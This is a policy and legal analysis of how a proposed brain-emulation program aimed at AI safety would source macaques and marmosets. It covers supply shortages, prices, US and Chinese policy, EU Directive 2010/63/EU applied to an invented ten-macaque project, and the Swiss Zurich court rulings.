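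A government can also get monkeys by diverting them from other research. During the pandemic, NIH reserved the scarce animals at its centres for research that could shorten it or save lives, and other scientists had to wait. NIH's own neurology institute went three years without using macaques.

A crash program with the same priority could get its animals almost immediately. The centres and other federally supported colonies bred more than 4,000 rhesus monkeys in 2021, so a sample of 182 would be less than 5 percent of one year's births. Marmosets would be harder to find at short notice, since the same colonies bred only 194 that year and the illustrative sample is 234. Taking monkeys in this way would not add to the supply, so officials would have to put brain emulation ahead of research on diseases such as HIV and Alzheimer's. A program that needed thousands of monkeys would displace much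 of that research.

### Smuggling charges and airlines that refuse monkeys

Supply from the countries that replaced China also ran into problems. In November 2022 American prosecutors charged eight people, including two Cambodian forestry officials, over an alleged scheme to export wild-caught macaques with papers that listed them as captive-bred. A jury in Miami acquitted one of the officials, Masphal Kry, in March 2024. By then Charles River, one of the largest American buyers, had suspended shipments from Cambodia because of the case.

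False paperwork would cause scientific as well as legal problems for an emulation program, because a team comparing brains needs to know how old each monkey is and how it has lived. The National Academies recommend breeding more monkeys in the United States partly because buyers could then be sure of an animal's origin, age and previous use.

Campaigners have tried to stop the trade through conservation law. In July 2026 the US Fish and Wildlife Service refused, for the second time in three years, to consider listing the cynomolgus macaque as endangered, according to *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service for the Second Time Rejects Activists' Petition* (2026) by NABR, a lobby group for animal research. A bill in Congress would ban all imports of monkeys for laboratories. Davis Vanguard's *PETA Report Raises Concerns About Drug-Resistant Shigella in Monkey Experimentation Industry* (2026) lists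 Greg Steube, a Republican, and Dina Titus, a Democrat, as sponsors.

Even after buying monkeys, a laboratory may struggle to transport them. Under public pressure, most scheduled airlines have stopped carrying monkeys for research. Egypt Air, Kenya Airways and Air France stopped in 2022, and Air France was the last major airline still flying them internationally. The long voyage by ship harms the animals, so importers depend on charter flights. American laboratories increasingly move monkeys by road. In 2022 a lorry carrying monkeys crashed in Pennsylvania, and several of the animals had to be killed.

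A crash program could charter aircraft or use military ones, so the airlines alone would not stop it. But the airlines do make it harder for small laboratories to take part, and long road journeys add stress before an experiment begins. A program could avoid most of the transport by making its recordings where the monkeys were born and shipping only preserved brains.

### Prices and waiting lists in 2026

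China once supplied monkeys to other countries but is now short of them. Business Standard's *How China's biotech research boom is sending lab monkey prices higher* gives an average price of about 103,000 yuan per monkey in 2025. In June 2026, a state laboratory paid 178,000 yuan ($26,294) each for 40 cynomolgus monkeys, according to NDTV Profit's *$26,000 Lab Monkeys Show China's Quest to Rival US Biotech*. By July, an adult female cost more than 200,000 yuan.

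The cause this time is demand from Chinese companies, which are developing many more drugs. Testing a single drug can take from a dozen to 100 monkeys. According to Semafor's *China’s biotech boom drives up lab monkey prices* (2026), breeders did not enlarge their colonies during an investment slump in 2023 and cannot now make up for the lost years of breeding.

Several Chinese breeders told reporters that they had sold all their monkeys for the year and were supplying only regular customers, according to Global Times' *Lab monkeys top $29,000 amid supply crunch driven by booming drug R&D*. One in Sichuan had animals just over two years old, which would not reach the minimum research age of three until 2027. Some scientists have had to put studies on hold (Peng, *China's lab monkey prices hit Covid-era highs on new drug R&D demand*, 2026). A consultant quoted by NDTV Profit says the shortage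 usually adds four months to planning a study, and sometimes ten.

Western prices are similar or higher. Some monkeys in the United States sold for more than $50,000 as recently as 2024. In France, prices have reached €30,000, and the national research agency CNRS is building its own breeding facilities. Kirk Leech, director of the European Animal Research Association, warned in 2023 that monkey research in Europe would dwindle, and in some places stop, unless the shortage was solved (EARA's *Monkeys are vital in US biomedical research*). European laboratories also have fewer suppliers to choose from, because EU law restricts which captive-bred monkeys they may use.

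A program that expects to spend billions on wiring maps could easily afford any of these prices. At $50,000 each, 182 macaques would cost $9.1 million. The program could outbid drug companies for them, but every monkey it bought would leave one fewer for other laboratories. Higher prices encourage breeders to expand, but it takes four or five years for expansion to produce more monkeys.

### American monkey research since 2025

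The United States has the largest stock of research monkeys in the West, with more than 100,000 in laboratories, breeding centres and holding facilities. Its seven national primate research centres, which NIH funds at universities and research institutes, also have surgeons, vets and handlers whose skills a program could not quickly teach to new staff. Inflation cut the real value of the centres' main federal grants by more than 23 percent between 2012 and 2022, before the present political pressure began.

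In April 2025 NIH announced plans to reduce the use of animals in the research it funds. In July it said it would stop issuing calls for proposals that support only animal models. The Transmitter's *Two primate centers drop primate from their name* reports that the centres in Washington state and at Tulane University have since removed "primate" from their names. Deborah Fuller of the Washington centre suspected that officials were judging applications by single words.

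Opposition now comes from both parties. In The Economist's *A bipartisan coalition is taking aim at animal research*, a campaigner from the conservative group White Coat Waste says NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, promised him he would work towards ending all research on cats, dogs and primates. NIH did not comment, so the campaigner is the only source for the promise. In Oregon, Democrats have applied some of the fiercest pressure on the state's primate centre, and Governor Tina Kotek has called for its closure.

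So far NIH has changed its language more than its spending. In January 2026 Bonnie Nagel, interim chief research officer of the university that runs the Oregon centre, told its board that the university was still receiving "award after award after award", according to Willamette Week's *Despite Trump Administration Threats, Federal Funds Keep Flowing to Primate Center* (2026). That November the campaign group Rise for Animals was still complaining, in *No More Monkey Labs*, that NIH's funding decisions did not match its words. But The Transmitter's *U.S. national primate research centers face an uncertain future* (2026) describes directors trying to adapt on flat funding while China builds up its own facilities.

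The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has gone further, deciding in November 2025 to phase out all its monkey research, most of which concerned HIV. It later proposed sending hundreds of the animals to a sanctuary in Texas. Six of the national primate centres and more than 15 allied organisations opposed the plan in May 2026, according to the campaign group Rise for Animals.

Oregon's centre is the largest of the seven, with about 5,000 monkeys. After NIH approached Oregon Health & Science University, the university's board voted in February 2026 to spend 180 days negotiating over turning the centre into a sanctuary. Willamette Week's *OHSU Will Negotiate With Feds Over Turning Primate Center Into Sanctuary* (2026) reports that the board let scientists continue existing research and apply for new grants, but told the centre to stop unnecessary breeding during the negotiations.

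The talks failed because the university did not expect lasting federal money for a sanctuary. On 27 July the board chose a compromise, described in Willamette Week's *OHSU Board Approves Plan to Deemphasize—but Not Eliminate—Medical Center’s Monkey Research* (2026). The centre will develop alternatives to animal experiments, limit breeding, end its sales of monkeys to other laboratories and send many of its animals to sanctuaries. It will continue monkey research where it has unique abilities and no good alternative exists. The university's president would not say how many monkeys will remain, but expects a detailed plan by early 2027.

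An emulation program might qualify for that exception, because no other method allows long recordings and perturbation in an intact primate brain. But it could no longer rely on Oregon for animals. The resolution also drops genetic diversity as a major aim of the colony. Willamette Week's *Under New Proposal, OHSU Primate Center Would Change Gears* (2026) quotes a union leader who thinks research will suffer from this change.

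Shrinking a colony is much quicker than rebuilding it. If the centre halved its breeding stock and a later government changed its mind, the colony would need about five years to recover, even if it kept every daughter for breeding. Skilled staff might have left by then. The National Academies found that primate centres were already losing such staff to private companies and that many of the centres' buildings were close to full. They also noted that setting up a colony able to supply 1,000 monkeys a year takes longer than a normal five-year grant.

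A government that backed a crash program could pay for staff and buildings and reverse NIH's policy. But it would face opposition from members of both parties, and it would already have told the public that science was moving away from animals. A program that depended on American monkeys would therefore be wise to secure a colony before a pause began, because the existing colonies might not last until then.

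### Moving the experiments to China

Scientists who defend the American centres often argue that closing them will not end the research. Jeff Jensen, a professor at the Oregon university, told Willamette Week that closure would "simply move this to less regulated institutions around the world" (*OHSU Board to Consider Turning Hillsboro Primate Research Center Into Sanctuary*, 2026). Jensen has an interest in keeping the centre open, but his prediction is plausible. China regulates invasive monkey work more lightly, as Science reported in October 2025, and the neuroscientist Nikos Logothetis has moved his work there from Germany.

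A Western-led program would gain most from China if it could use experienced surgical teams, large monkey colonies and imaging centres in one country. But the colonies are fully booked, so the program would gain less than one would expect given China's lighter regulation. Without a Chinese state partner, it would have to wait behind drug companies that have bought from the same breeders for years. A state partner could get it monkeys sooner, but would also have a large say in how the program was run.

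Relying on a rival country would be risky. China stopped exporting monkeys in 2020 with almost no warning, and it could just as suddenly stop recordings or preserved brains from leaving the country. If the pause depended on an agreement between the United States and China, a dispute over the agreement could also halt the program meant to use the time. Western scientists could check a wiring map if they had the tissue, but they could not repeat a recording from an animal that had died.

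Cooperation between the United States and China is already difficult. No American institutions belong to the primate mapping consortium, and NIH has made it harder to work with foreign laboratories. Hongkui Zeng, who directs the Allen Institute for Brain Science, told Science that the two countries' brain-mapping efforts are "highly complementary" but that her institute cannot collaborate directly with the consortium for now. An agreement to pause AI might improve relations enough to allow collaboration. A joint program would be easier to defend than one in which Western governments paid and China did the experiments, because both sides would hold the data and share responsibility for the animals.

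A program that pays for experiments abroad because regulators at home would refuse them could be accused of exporting the suffering. The monkeys would undergo the same operations, possibly with less protection, and voters in the paying country would find it harder to learn what happened. The argument that someone else would do the experiments anyway may be true of drug testing, but it is a poor defence of an emulation program, whose experiments would take place only because the program paid for them.

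Some funders' rules would also restrict the work. Horizon Europe, the EU's research fund, pays for work outside the EU only if it would be legal in at least one member state. This would allow ordinary monkey recordings, which are legal in several member states, but not procedures that every member state forbids. Charities and universities have their own ethics policies, and a collaborator who cannot get approval at home may have to leave the project even if the experiment is legal in China.

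### Whether welfare standards could travel with the money

A funder could try to answer these objections by making its own welfare standards a condition of payment. Similarly, Mu-ming Poo, who chairs the mapping consortium, told Science that the consortium will meet or exceed the ethical standards of all its member countries.

Taken literally, Poo's promise means that the strictest member's rules would apply everywhere. German rules on pain relief, housing and when to end an experiment would then protect a monkey in Shanghai, which would answer much of the charge that the program exports suffering. But the program would also lose the advantage of lighter regulation, because an experiment that a German authority would reject could not go ahead in China either.

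Moving abroad could still save time if the standards were the same but decisions came faster. A regulator with enough staff might approve an experiment in weeks when another would take many months, without allowing any more suffering. A program could honestly defend moving for that reason, or to be near a large colony or a good microscope. It should be able to show that its experiments would have passed review at home, perhaps by asking an ethics committee there to assess them first.

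Nobody outside China could rely on a promise alone, so the funder would need its own vets in the laboratory, unannounced inspections, published records of deaths and complications, and the right to stop paying. These terms are easiest to get before the money is spent. Once a program had a year of recordings from trained monkeys that would take another five years to replace, it would find it very hard to end the arrangement over a welfare violation.

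## How European Union law would treat an emulation project

The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU* sets the rules for animal experiments in all 27 member states, and a funder could write its welfare standards into contracts. Each country implements the directive through its own laws, so a laboratory applies to an authority in its own country. The main conditions are the same in every member state, and none of them mentions brain emulation or AI.

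The legal rules are easier to understand through an invented project. A team in an EU country wants to implant probes in the brains of ten rhesus macaques, record from them for two years while they do visual tasks, then kill them and map the wiring around the probes. The team will try to predict the recordings using rules learned from mice. It will test five areas of the cortex, with two animals per area. Its funding comes from a crash program that aims to emulate a human brain in order to make advanced AI safer.

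### Which experiments need permission

Article 3 defines a procedure as any scientific or educational use of an animal that may cause at least as much pain, suffering, distress or lasting harm as the insertion of a needle. The law still covers an experiment done under anaesthesia, even if the animal feels nothing. Opening a macaque's skull is clearly a procedure, so the team needs authorisation. Keeping the animal in a restraint chair for hours is very probably a procedure too.

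Killing an animal solely for its organs or tissue does not count as a procedure. This exception does not cover the team's monkeys, because the team will have experimented on them for two years before killing them. But a team that wanted only a wiring map could kill a healthy macaque for its brain without a project authorisation, and no official would have to weigh the monkey's death against the value of the map. The rules on breeding, housing and humane killing would still apply, because they also protect animals bred for their tissue.

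The scope of the exception is unclear. Laboratories kill the anaesthetised animal by pumping in the fixative, so they begin to preserve the brain before death. An authority could regard this as a way of killing, since Annex IV allows unlisted methods on unconscious animals that will not wake up. It could instead regard the pumping as a procedure under terminal anaesthesia, which needs authorisation.

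The law covers live vertebrates other than humans, mammal foetuses in the last third of their development, and cephalopods such as octopuses. It does not cover worms or flies. It covers fish larvae once they feed independently, which zebrafish do at about five days old. The ZAPBench larva was six days old, so a European team would probably need authorisation to repeat that experiment. Younger larvae are exempt unless the team lets them live past the point of independent feeding and the experiment is likely to make them suffer after that.

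| Experiment | Project authorisation |
|---|---|
| Recording from and mapping a fly | Not needed |
| Filming a zebrafish larva that cannot yet feed itself, then killing it | Not needed |
| Filming a six-day-old larva with its head held still | Probably needed |
| Killing a mouse or macaque only to map its brain | Not needed, unless preserving the brain counts as a procedure |
| Injecting a mouse's brain with PRISM viruses, then mapping it | Needed |
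| Recording from ten macaques, then mapping their brains | Needed |
| Any experiment on an emulated mouse | Not needed |

The last row follows from the word "live" in Article 1. A European laboratory would have no duty under this law to follow Sandberg's principle of analogy and treat an emulated mouse like a real one, however accurate the emulation became.

### Whether AI safety is a permitted purpose

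The European Union allows procedures only for the purposes listed in Article 5:

- basic research
- applied research on disease, on physiological conditions, or on the welfare of animals and the conditions in which farmers rear them
- the development and testing of drugs, foods and other products for any of those applied aims
- protection of the natural environment, in the interests of human or animal health or welfare
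- preservation of species
- higher education and professional training
- forensic inquiries

AI safety is not on the list. An authority would be right to reject the argument that, because an AI catastrophe could injure or kill a great many people, AI safety falls under the prevention of "disease, ill-health or other abnormality or their effects in human beings". On that reading, research on safer bridges would also qualify, and the list would exclude very little.

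The project therefore has to qualify as basic research, and there is a good case that it does. Article 3 does not define the term, which ordinarily means work done to understand something rather than to produce a particular application. Testing whether wiring predicts activity in primate cortex fits that description, and a neuroscientist with no interest in AI could propose the same experiment. Article 5 also concerns the purpose of the procedures, which may differ from the funder's motive.

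An opponent would reply that the program is an engineering effort and that its experiments are steps towards a product. Recital 12 in the Directive's preamble gives this reply some support, because it would confine animal experiments to areas that may ultimately benefit human or animal health, or the environment. A preamble cannot override an article, but courts use it to interpret unclear terms such as "basic research".

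The opponent's argument is weak against a project that uses ten macaques to test a hypothesis. It would become stronger if the program then repeated the recording in all 91 areas of the macaque cortex only to fill in a model's settings. As the law is now written, the program's interest in AI safety neither qualifies the ten-macaque project nor rules it out.

### The extra conditions for monkeys

Article 8 allows applied research on monkeys only if it aims to prevent, diagnose or treat conditions that threaten people's lives or reduce their ability to function. Basic research has no such requirement, so the team does not have to promise a treatment. Recital 17 is worded more strictly and would permit primate use "only in those biomedical areas essential for the benefit of human beings", but it also names basic research as an acceptable use, so the project should meet this condition too.

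Two groups of primates have more protection than the rest. A project cannot use species on the EU's list of those most threatened by trade for basic research, unless the animals fall under an exception for captive breeding. The rhesus macaque is not on that list. Projects cannot use great apes except in emergencies that Article 55 defines narrowly, so an emulation program could not use chimpanzees as a last step before moving to people.

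The team must also give scientific reasons why only non-human primates would be suitable. It could point to primates' larger network of inhibitory neurons, and to the balance of receptors, which varies across the cortex in primates but hardly varies in mice. The team wants to find out whether rules from mice hold in a primate brain, and more experiments on mice cannot show that. SCHEER, a scientific committee that advises the European Commission, accepts similar reasons in its 2017 opinion, *The need for non-human primates in biomedical research, production and testing*. It notes that neuroscientists generally use monkeys where rodents lack the relevant brain structures, connections or abilities.

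Article 4 could cause more trouble, because it makes the 3Rs a legal requirement. An authority could ask whether the team had already tried its rules on the published MICrONS recordings and on human tissue. SCHEER recommends using low-risk recordings from consenting patients, although it warns that data from an injured human brain cannot replace controlled experiments on animals. A team whose rules had already passed such tests could answer well. A crash program that started on monkeys before it had results from fish and mice would find it much harder to show that it needed monkeys yet.

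### Where the macaques may come from

Article 10 requires that mice, zebrafish and all primates used in laboratories be bred for research. Monkeys must also either have a parent that was itself bred in captivity or come from a colony that takes in no wild animals. This condition is meant to end the capture of wild animals for breeding. It has applied to marmosets since 2013. For macaques, it was to apply five years after a feasibility study due by November 2017, unless the study recommended waiting longer.

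The ten macaques qualify if their breeder can prove their ancestry. Article 31 makes this easier because it requires every research monkey in the EU to have a personal file that stays with it from birth.

The rule matters more to a program that wants to found a colony quickly with wild-caught adults. Their infants could not go to a laboratory but could start to breed at about four. The next generation would need another three or four years to grow up. The colony would supply its first usable monkeys after eight or nine years. Authorities can grant exemptions for scientific reasons, but wanting to finish before a pause ends is not obviously one.

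### How much suffering the law allows

Article 15 requires authorities to put every procedure in one of four severity categories, which Annex VIII defines:

- Non-recovery: the animal is under general anaesthesia throughout and never wakes up.
- Mild: the animal is likely to feel mild pain, suffering or distress for a short time.
- Moderate: the pain, suffering or distress is moderate but short, or mild but long-lasting.
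- Severe: it is severe, or moderate and long-lasting.

The severity category depends on the worst effects an individual animal is likely to experience after the team has done what it can to reduce them. Officials must also consider how suffering accumulates and how far the experiment prevents natural behaviour. The annex gives opening the skull, with anaesthesia and proper pain relief, as an example of a moderate procedure. It lists prolonged, complete isolation of social animals such as monkeys as severe, so the team should house its macaques together.

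The length of the project makes it hard to classify. Two years of restraint and limited drinking make the project moderate in severity if the burden they impose is mild, and severe if that burden is moderate.

SCHEER reports that assessors generally rate the welfare impact of recording from awake monkeys as high, because the animals undergo many procedures, repeated over months or years. Some monkeys spend up to six hours a day in a chair on most days. The opinion also cites Pickard's review of laboratory records on macaques and marmosets, mostly from the UK. Among macaques with long-term implants, 39 percent developed an infection around the implant. One percent of animals had a brain infection. In 26 of 234 cases, staff had to kill an animal early to end its suffering, and 42 percent of those deaths were due to the procedures.

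At those rates, about four of the ten macaques would get an infection around the implant, and one would probably have to die early. The chance of at least one brain infection would be roughly one in ten. The records are from before 2013, and techniques have improved since, so these estimates may be too high.

Researchers also tend to be optimistic about severity. SCHEER mentions four cases in which monkeys failed to cope and had to be killed early. The researchers had called the procedures moderate, but the British authority considered them clear examples of severe suffering. The invented team would probably propose "moderate" too, and a cautious authority would have good reason to choose "severe".

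A severe rating would not stop the project. Article 15 prohibits a procedure only if it causes severe suffering that is likely to last and cannot be relieved. The team can meet this limit by treating complications quickly and agreeing in advance when to kill a monkey that does not recover. The limit would be a problem only if an authority judged the restraint itself to be severe distress, because the team could not relieve that without ending the experiment. That judgement would be hard to defend for most macaques, which learn to enter the chair and keep working in it. It would be easier to defend for a monkey that never settles, so the team should plan to remove any such animal from the study.

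A severe rating would still give the authority more harm to weigh, and Article 16 would normally prevent other projects from reusing the animals. A program trying to use fewer monkeys by passing them between teams would therefore have to keep the suffering in each experiment at or below moderate.

### Weighing suffering against benefit

Article 38 requires an authority to carry out a harm-benefit analysis before it approves a project. The authority must decide whether the animals' suffering "is justified by the expected outcome taking into account ethical considerations", and whether the project may ultimately benefit people, animals or the environment. There is no scoring system, so two careful authorities could reach different decisions on the same application.

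The case for AI safety is stronger under Article 38 than under Article 5, because Article 38 refers to benefits for "human beings" without limiting them to health. An authority that followed this wording could count a lower risk of catastrophe as a benefit. It could also refuse to do so if it interpreted the article in light of recital 12, which mentions only health and the environment.

Even an authority willing to count the benefit would have reasons to give it little weight. The benefit would follow only if the rules worked in monkeys, the program completed a human emulation, a global pause on AI lasted long enough, and emulated people then made AI safer. If each of these had an even chance, the chance of all four would be about 6 percent, and ten macaques would contribute only a small part of the result. An application can hardly rely on a pause before governments have agreed to one.

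An authority could not tell a good project from a wasteful one by multiplying a probability by the number of lives at stake. A supporter could argue that 6 percent is a great deal when the aim is to prevent a disaster that might kill millions of people, and that even a tiny probability of saving that many lives makes the suffering of ten monkeys seem negligible. But the same calculation would justify using ten thousand monkeys, or hurting them far more. The limits on purposes and on lasting severe suffering would apply whatever the result.

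SCHEER wants ethics committees to ensure that the more harmful and long-lasting primate studies go ahead only if they have a very high likelihood of scientific, medical or social benefit. Making AI safer would be a social benefit, but nobody can say the project is very likely to achieve it. The scientific benefit is much more certain. Whether the predictions succeed or fail, neuroscientists will learn something about five areas of primate cortex that they could not have learned from mice.

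The team could also claim a benefit to animals, because an emulation might one day replace some of them in laboratories. SCHEER describes the Human Brain Project's simulations as replacement techniques that rely partly on recordings from animals. An authority would be entitled to ask why the team should succeed when that project ended without a simulated brain that could replace a living one.

Few officials could judge the claims about AI. Article 38 requires authorities to consider expertise in the relevant animal research, experimental design, veterinary practice and animal care. They may also seek independent opinions, and would probably need one for this project. The most dependable application would rely on the scientific benefit and present AI safety as an additional but uncertain benefit. The project could pass on that basis, but authorities have the most freedom to refuse it at this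 stage.

### Deadlines, publication and assessment afterwards

Article 41 gives the authority 40 working days to decide, which it can extend once by up to 15 working days for a complex project, making 11 weeks at most. But the period begins only when the application is complete, so requests for missing information can add months. The team cannot treat silence as approval, because Article 36 forbids starting without authorisation.

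An authorisation lasts no more than five years under Article 40. A year of training and two years of recording fit within that, and the team can map the brains later without a licence, because the animals will be dead. The team needs another favourable evaluation before it can add an operation or lengthen the sessions. This would slow a crash program, which would probably revise its methods often. Inspectors must visit every laboratory that uses primates at least once a year.

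Article 43 requires member states to publish a plain-language summary of each approved project. The summary gives the aims, the expected harms and benefits, and the number and kinds of animals, but not the name of the laboratory. Anyone could read that ten macaques would spend two years with implants for research connected to brain emulation. If the summary mentioned only basic research while the program's funders gave interviews about AI, it would describe the science accurately, but critics could fairly accuse the team of hiding its purpose.

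When a project ends, Article 39 requires the authority to assess it again if it used primates or involved severe procedures. Officials check whether the project achieved its aims, how much the animals actually suffered, and what others could do better. A poor result would count against the next application. These assessments would be of little help to a program running many monkey projects at once, because most of its animals would already be in use when the first assessment came out.

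### Whether a government could declare an emergency

Article 55 contains three safeguard clauses that let a member state depart from the normal limits, but none of them adds AI safety to the permitted purposes.

One clause allows medical research on monkeys for conditions less serious than Article 8 requires. Another allows the use of great apes to preserve a species or to respond to an unexpected outbreak of a life-threatening or debilitating clinical condition in people. An AI system escaping human control would not count as such an outbreak, even if it were an emergency, because it is not a clinical condition.

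The remaining clause lets a state allow the worst kind of experiment the law recognises, one that causes severe, lasting suffering that nobody can relieve, for "exceptional and scientifically justifiable reasons". The invented project does not need this clause, but the clause does not mention disease, so a government could try to use it for another emulation project that already qualified as basic research. The government would have to inform the Commission and the other member states immediately. The Commission would put the matter to a committee of national representatives within 30 days, and then either authorise the measure for a limited time or order the state to revoke it.

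A government might instead argue that the program is a matter of national security, which the EU treaties leave to member states. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a state cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. The argument would be particularly weak for ordinary neuroscience in a university laboratory.

Amending Article 5 would be the secure way to make AI safety a permitted purpose. The Commission can update most of the annexes itself, but Parliament and the member states' governments would have to agree to change an article. Parliament adopted its position on the present law in May 2009, and member states did not have to apply that law until January 2013. A similar delay would take up more than a third of a ten-year pause.

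### Pressure to tighten the rules

Parliament is more likely to ask for stricter rules than for a new exception. In 2007 it urged the Commission to set a timetable for replacing all primates in experiments. The Commission replied that it could not name a date, and the 2010 law sets full replacement as a final goal without a deadline.

Campaigners have since used the European Citizens' Initiative, a petition that the Commission must answer if at least a million people sign it. The Commission does not have to propose the law they ask for. "Stop Vivisection" collected about 1.17 million signatures and called for a new law to end animal experiments. In 2015 the Commission refused to repeal the existing law, arguing that animals needed its protection until alternatives were ready.

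Two years later SCHEER considered whether Europe could phase out experiments on primates. Its working group included a scientist from a Dutch primate centre and people from British organisations that promote alternatives. They concluded that nobody could yet give a timetable, and that a total ban would make further progress in some fields impossible, at least in Europe, and would probably push experiments to countries with lower welfare standards. For neuroscience, they wanted better treatment of awake monkeys during recordings, and scanners sharp enough to replace electrodes.

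The opinion gives the invented project some conditional support. It also calls for urgent systematic reviews of all primate research, to find out where monkeys have been poor models or have added little knowledge. An emulation program that could not show what it had learned from its first monkeys would do badly in such a review. The opinion dates from 2017, before most of the human recordings and expansion microscopy that a critic would now offer as alternatives.

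In 2021 the European Parliament voted by 667 to 4 for an action plan to end all experiments on animals, as Plant Based News reported. Such a resolution does not change the law. According to EARA's *EU rejects to phase-out call*, the Commission defended the existing rules and replied that it could not predict when other methods would be able to replace animals. EARA, which represents organisations that carry out or support animal research, welcomed the reply.

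A second citizens' initiative, "Save Cruelty-Free Cosmetics", gathered more than 1.2 million signatures and achieved more than the first. It asked for stronger protection of the EU's ban on cosmetics testing, changes to chemicals law, and a plan to phase out all animal experiments. In 2023 the European Commission promised a plan that would cover only chemical safety tests. It published this plan in June 2026 as the *Roadmap towards phasing out animal testing for chemical safety assessments*.

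The roadmap contains 22 actions and covers 15 areas of law, from pesticides to medical devices. New methods must protect people and the environment as well as the tests they replace do. The roadmap sets no final date for ending animal tests. Mondaq's *The End Of Animal Testing?*, a legal analysis, describes it as a statement of policy that creates no duties for companies until the EU changes the laws on particular products. The Commission has committed to taking the steps needed for its short-term actions by the end of 2029, and plans a conference by then to review progress.

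In late 2026 the work is still at an early stage. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has organised a workshop on how to apply the roadmap to pesticides and biocides, according to its *Workshop on implementing EC Roadmap on phasing out animal testing*. Separately, Redacción Médica's *Europa blinda la experimentación sin animales* (2026) reports that the EU's reform of medicines law widens the definition of a non-clinical study to accommodate newer technologies.

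None of this applies to basic neuroscience. The roadmap might have little effect on the supply of monkeys, because it leaves out vaccines, antibodies and other biological medicines, and companies often test antibodies in monkeys. Its indirect effect could be larger, because each successful replacement in another field makes it harder to argue that monkeys are indispensable in neuroscience. The EU is putting 49 million euros into research on non-animal methods in 2026 and 2027.

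To stop the ten-macaque project by law, the EU would have to remove basic research from the uses Article 8 allows for monkeys. Parliament cannot introduce such an amendment itself, and the roadmap does not propose one. Member states also have limited freedom to pass stricter laws, because Article 2 lets them keep only those already in force on 9 November 2010.

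## Licence refusals and phase-out policies in European countries

Authorities have the most freedom to refuse a monkey experiment when they weigh suffering against benefit. Officials in Zurich and Bremen refused to allow basic research on the macaque brain on these grounds, and both disputes reached their countries' highest courts. The Zurich researchers lost and could not do their experiments. The Bremen laboratory won its first case, and in March 2026 it obtained permission to keep working while a second case continued.

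### The two Zurich projects

Switzerland is outside the EU, but its law also requires authorities to weigh an animal's suffering against the knowledge expected from an experiment. In early 2006, researchers at the Institute of Neuroinformatics, a joint institute of the University of Zurich and ETH Zurich, applied to carry out two projects.

One of them was about cortical circuits. According to the judgment of Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court, the Bundesgericht (2009), the researchers wanted to find out whether the cortex follows the same wiring rules in all mammals. They planned to compare 300 rats, 100 cats and 36 rhesus monkeys, and hoped to eventually develop a single theory of the cortex. Some animals would have brain tissue removed in a three-hour operation, and others would lie under anaesthesia for one to three days while electrodes recorded their neurons. Both groups would die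 without waking. The rest would receive tracer injections, recover for one to 14 days, and undergo a second, final operation.

The other project was about visual learning. The Bundesgericht's *BGE 135 II 405* (2009) describes how four rhesus monkeys would receive head posts and recording chambers in two operations. After three to twelve months of training, they would spend a year judging whether one line on a screen lay to the left or right of another. Sessions would last up to four hours, with their heads fixed. The monkeys would earn diluted fruit juice for correct answers and have no free access to water on those days. After the monkeys had spent one and a half to two years in the experiment, the researchers would kill them to see where the electrodes had been.

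The canton's animal experiments commission, an expert body that must include representatives of animal protection groups, advised against both projects. The veterinary office approved them anyway in October 2006, with conditions. In Zurich the commission can appeal against a licence, and it appealed against both, though in the circuits project it objected only to the use of monkeys. The canton's health department sided with the commission in February 2007, as did the cantonal court in March 2008. The researchers took both cases to the federal court and lost on 7 October 2009, even though the Federal Veterinary Office had supported them.

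### Uncertain benefit and the dignity of animals

The court started from the principle that freedom of research and the protection of animals have equal rank in the Swiss constitution, so an authority must weigh them against each other in each case. The court gave more weight to protecting human life and health than to understanding basic biological processes. An experiment expected to yield only basic knowledge, with no connection to health, would count for less than one expected to yield even a small medical gain.

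The court accepted that a theory of the cortex would be fundamentally important, but the researchers had written that they could not produce one in three years and would need a very long time. Medical uses were even further off. The court therefore agreed with the cantonal judges that the gain in knowledge was "extremely uncertain" and rated it low. For the visual learning project, two expert reviewers expected worthwhile scientific results, but the hoped-for benefit to stroke patients was so uncertain that the court rated the overall gain as fairly low.

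The benefit had to be weighed against the burden on the monkeys, which Swiss authorities grade from 0 to 3. The circuits project was graded 2, and the visual learning project 3, or at least 2. The judges pointed out that these grades are not quantities that can be subtracted from a benefit, so a low benefit and a high burden did not settle the matter by themselves.

The monkeys' dignity and closeness to people were decisive. The Swiss constitution requires lawmakers to respect the dignity of living beings when they regulate genetic engineering. The court reasoned that lawmakers can respect only something that exists, so animals must have dignity in other settings too. This dignity is not equal to human dignity, but it requires people to think about animals in some respects as they think about one another, and the court found the connection especially clear for monkeys. In the circuits case,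 the court also counted the large number of monkeys against the project. NZZ's *Affenversuche bleiben verboten* (2009) reports that the commission first used the dignity argument when it opposed these projects.

Monkey research remained legal after the ruling. The court said explicitly that authorities could still approve experiments of grade 2 or 3 if the expected benefit was large enough. Researchers in Zurich kept trying to conduct monkey experiments, and a chronology by the animal protection group Zürcher Tierschutz lists renewed disputes over them in 2010 and 2014.

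### The scientists' answer

The researchers argued that the law permits experiments to test a scientific hypothesis and does not rank basic research below applied research. They said an authority should not ask what practical use the knowledge will have, since all applied science depends on basic knowledge. The court replied that this would automatically give research priority over animals and leave little point in requiring a licence. It also noted that the researchers' own applications had mentioned future medical uses.

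That reply is convincing within its limits, because if any new knowledge justified any amount of suffering, there would be no need to weigh one against the other. But the researchers' argument about time was better. They said that results from the circuits project would probably contribute to a theory of the cortex in the long run, and that a licence lasts three years only so that officials can check regularly whether the work is still on course.

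The court answered that reaching the theory would take countless further animal experiments. An authority may count only the knowledge expected from the experiment in the application. Otherwise it would compare the benefit of many experiments with the harm done by one.

The court was right that this comparison would be unfair, but that does not mean the later benefit should be ignored. Suppose ten equally harmful experiments are all needed to produce a treatment. Crediting each of them with the whole treatment would count the benefit ten times. An authority could instead credit each experiment with a tenth of the benefit, reduced to reflect the chance that the series fails. The Zurich projects might still have failed this test, but the researchers would have received some credit for their long-term aim.

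### Why Zurich is the closest precedent for emulation

The circuits project had almost the same purpose as an emulation program, which would also compare species to find out whether rules about wiring carry over from small mammals to monkeys. The visual learning project used implants, head restraint and limited drinking, as an emulation program would. The hypothetical project with ten macaques and two years of recording would therefore combine the purpose of the first refused project with the burden of the second.

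A Swiss authority that followed the court's ruling would give no weight to AI safety as a benefit of the monkey test, because that benefit depends on so much later work.

The team's best response would be to ask a question it can answer within one licence, such as whether rules learned in mice predict activity in these five areas of macaque cortex. The team would have an answer after three years, whatever happens to the rest of the program. This is an advantage over the circuits project, whose central aim was a theory that nobody could promise. The answer would still be basic knowledge, though, and the court gives basic knowledge little weight when it has no medical use. Ten monkeys would also be easier to defend than 36, which is a reason not to apply for all 182 macaques in the illustrative sample at once.

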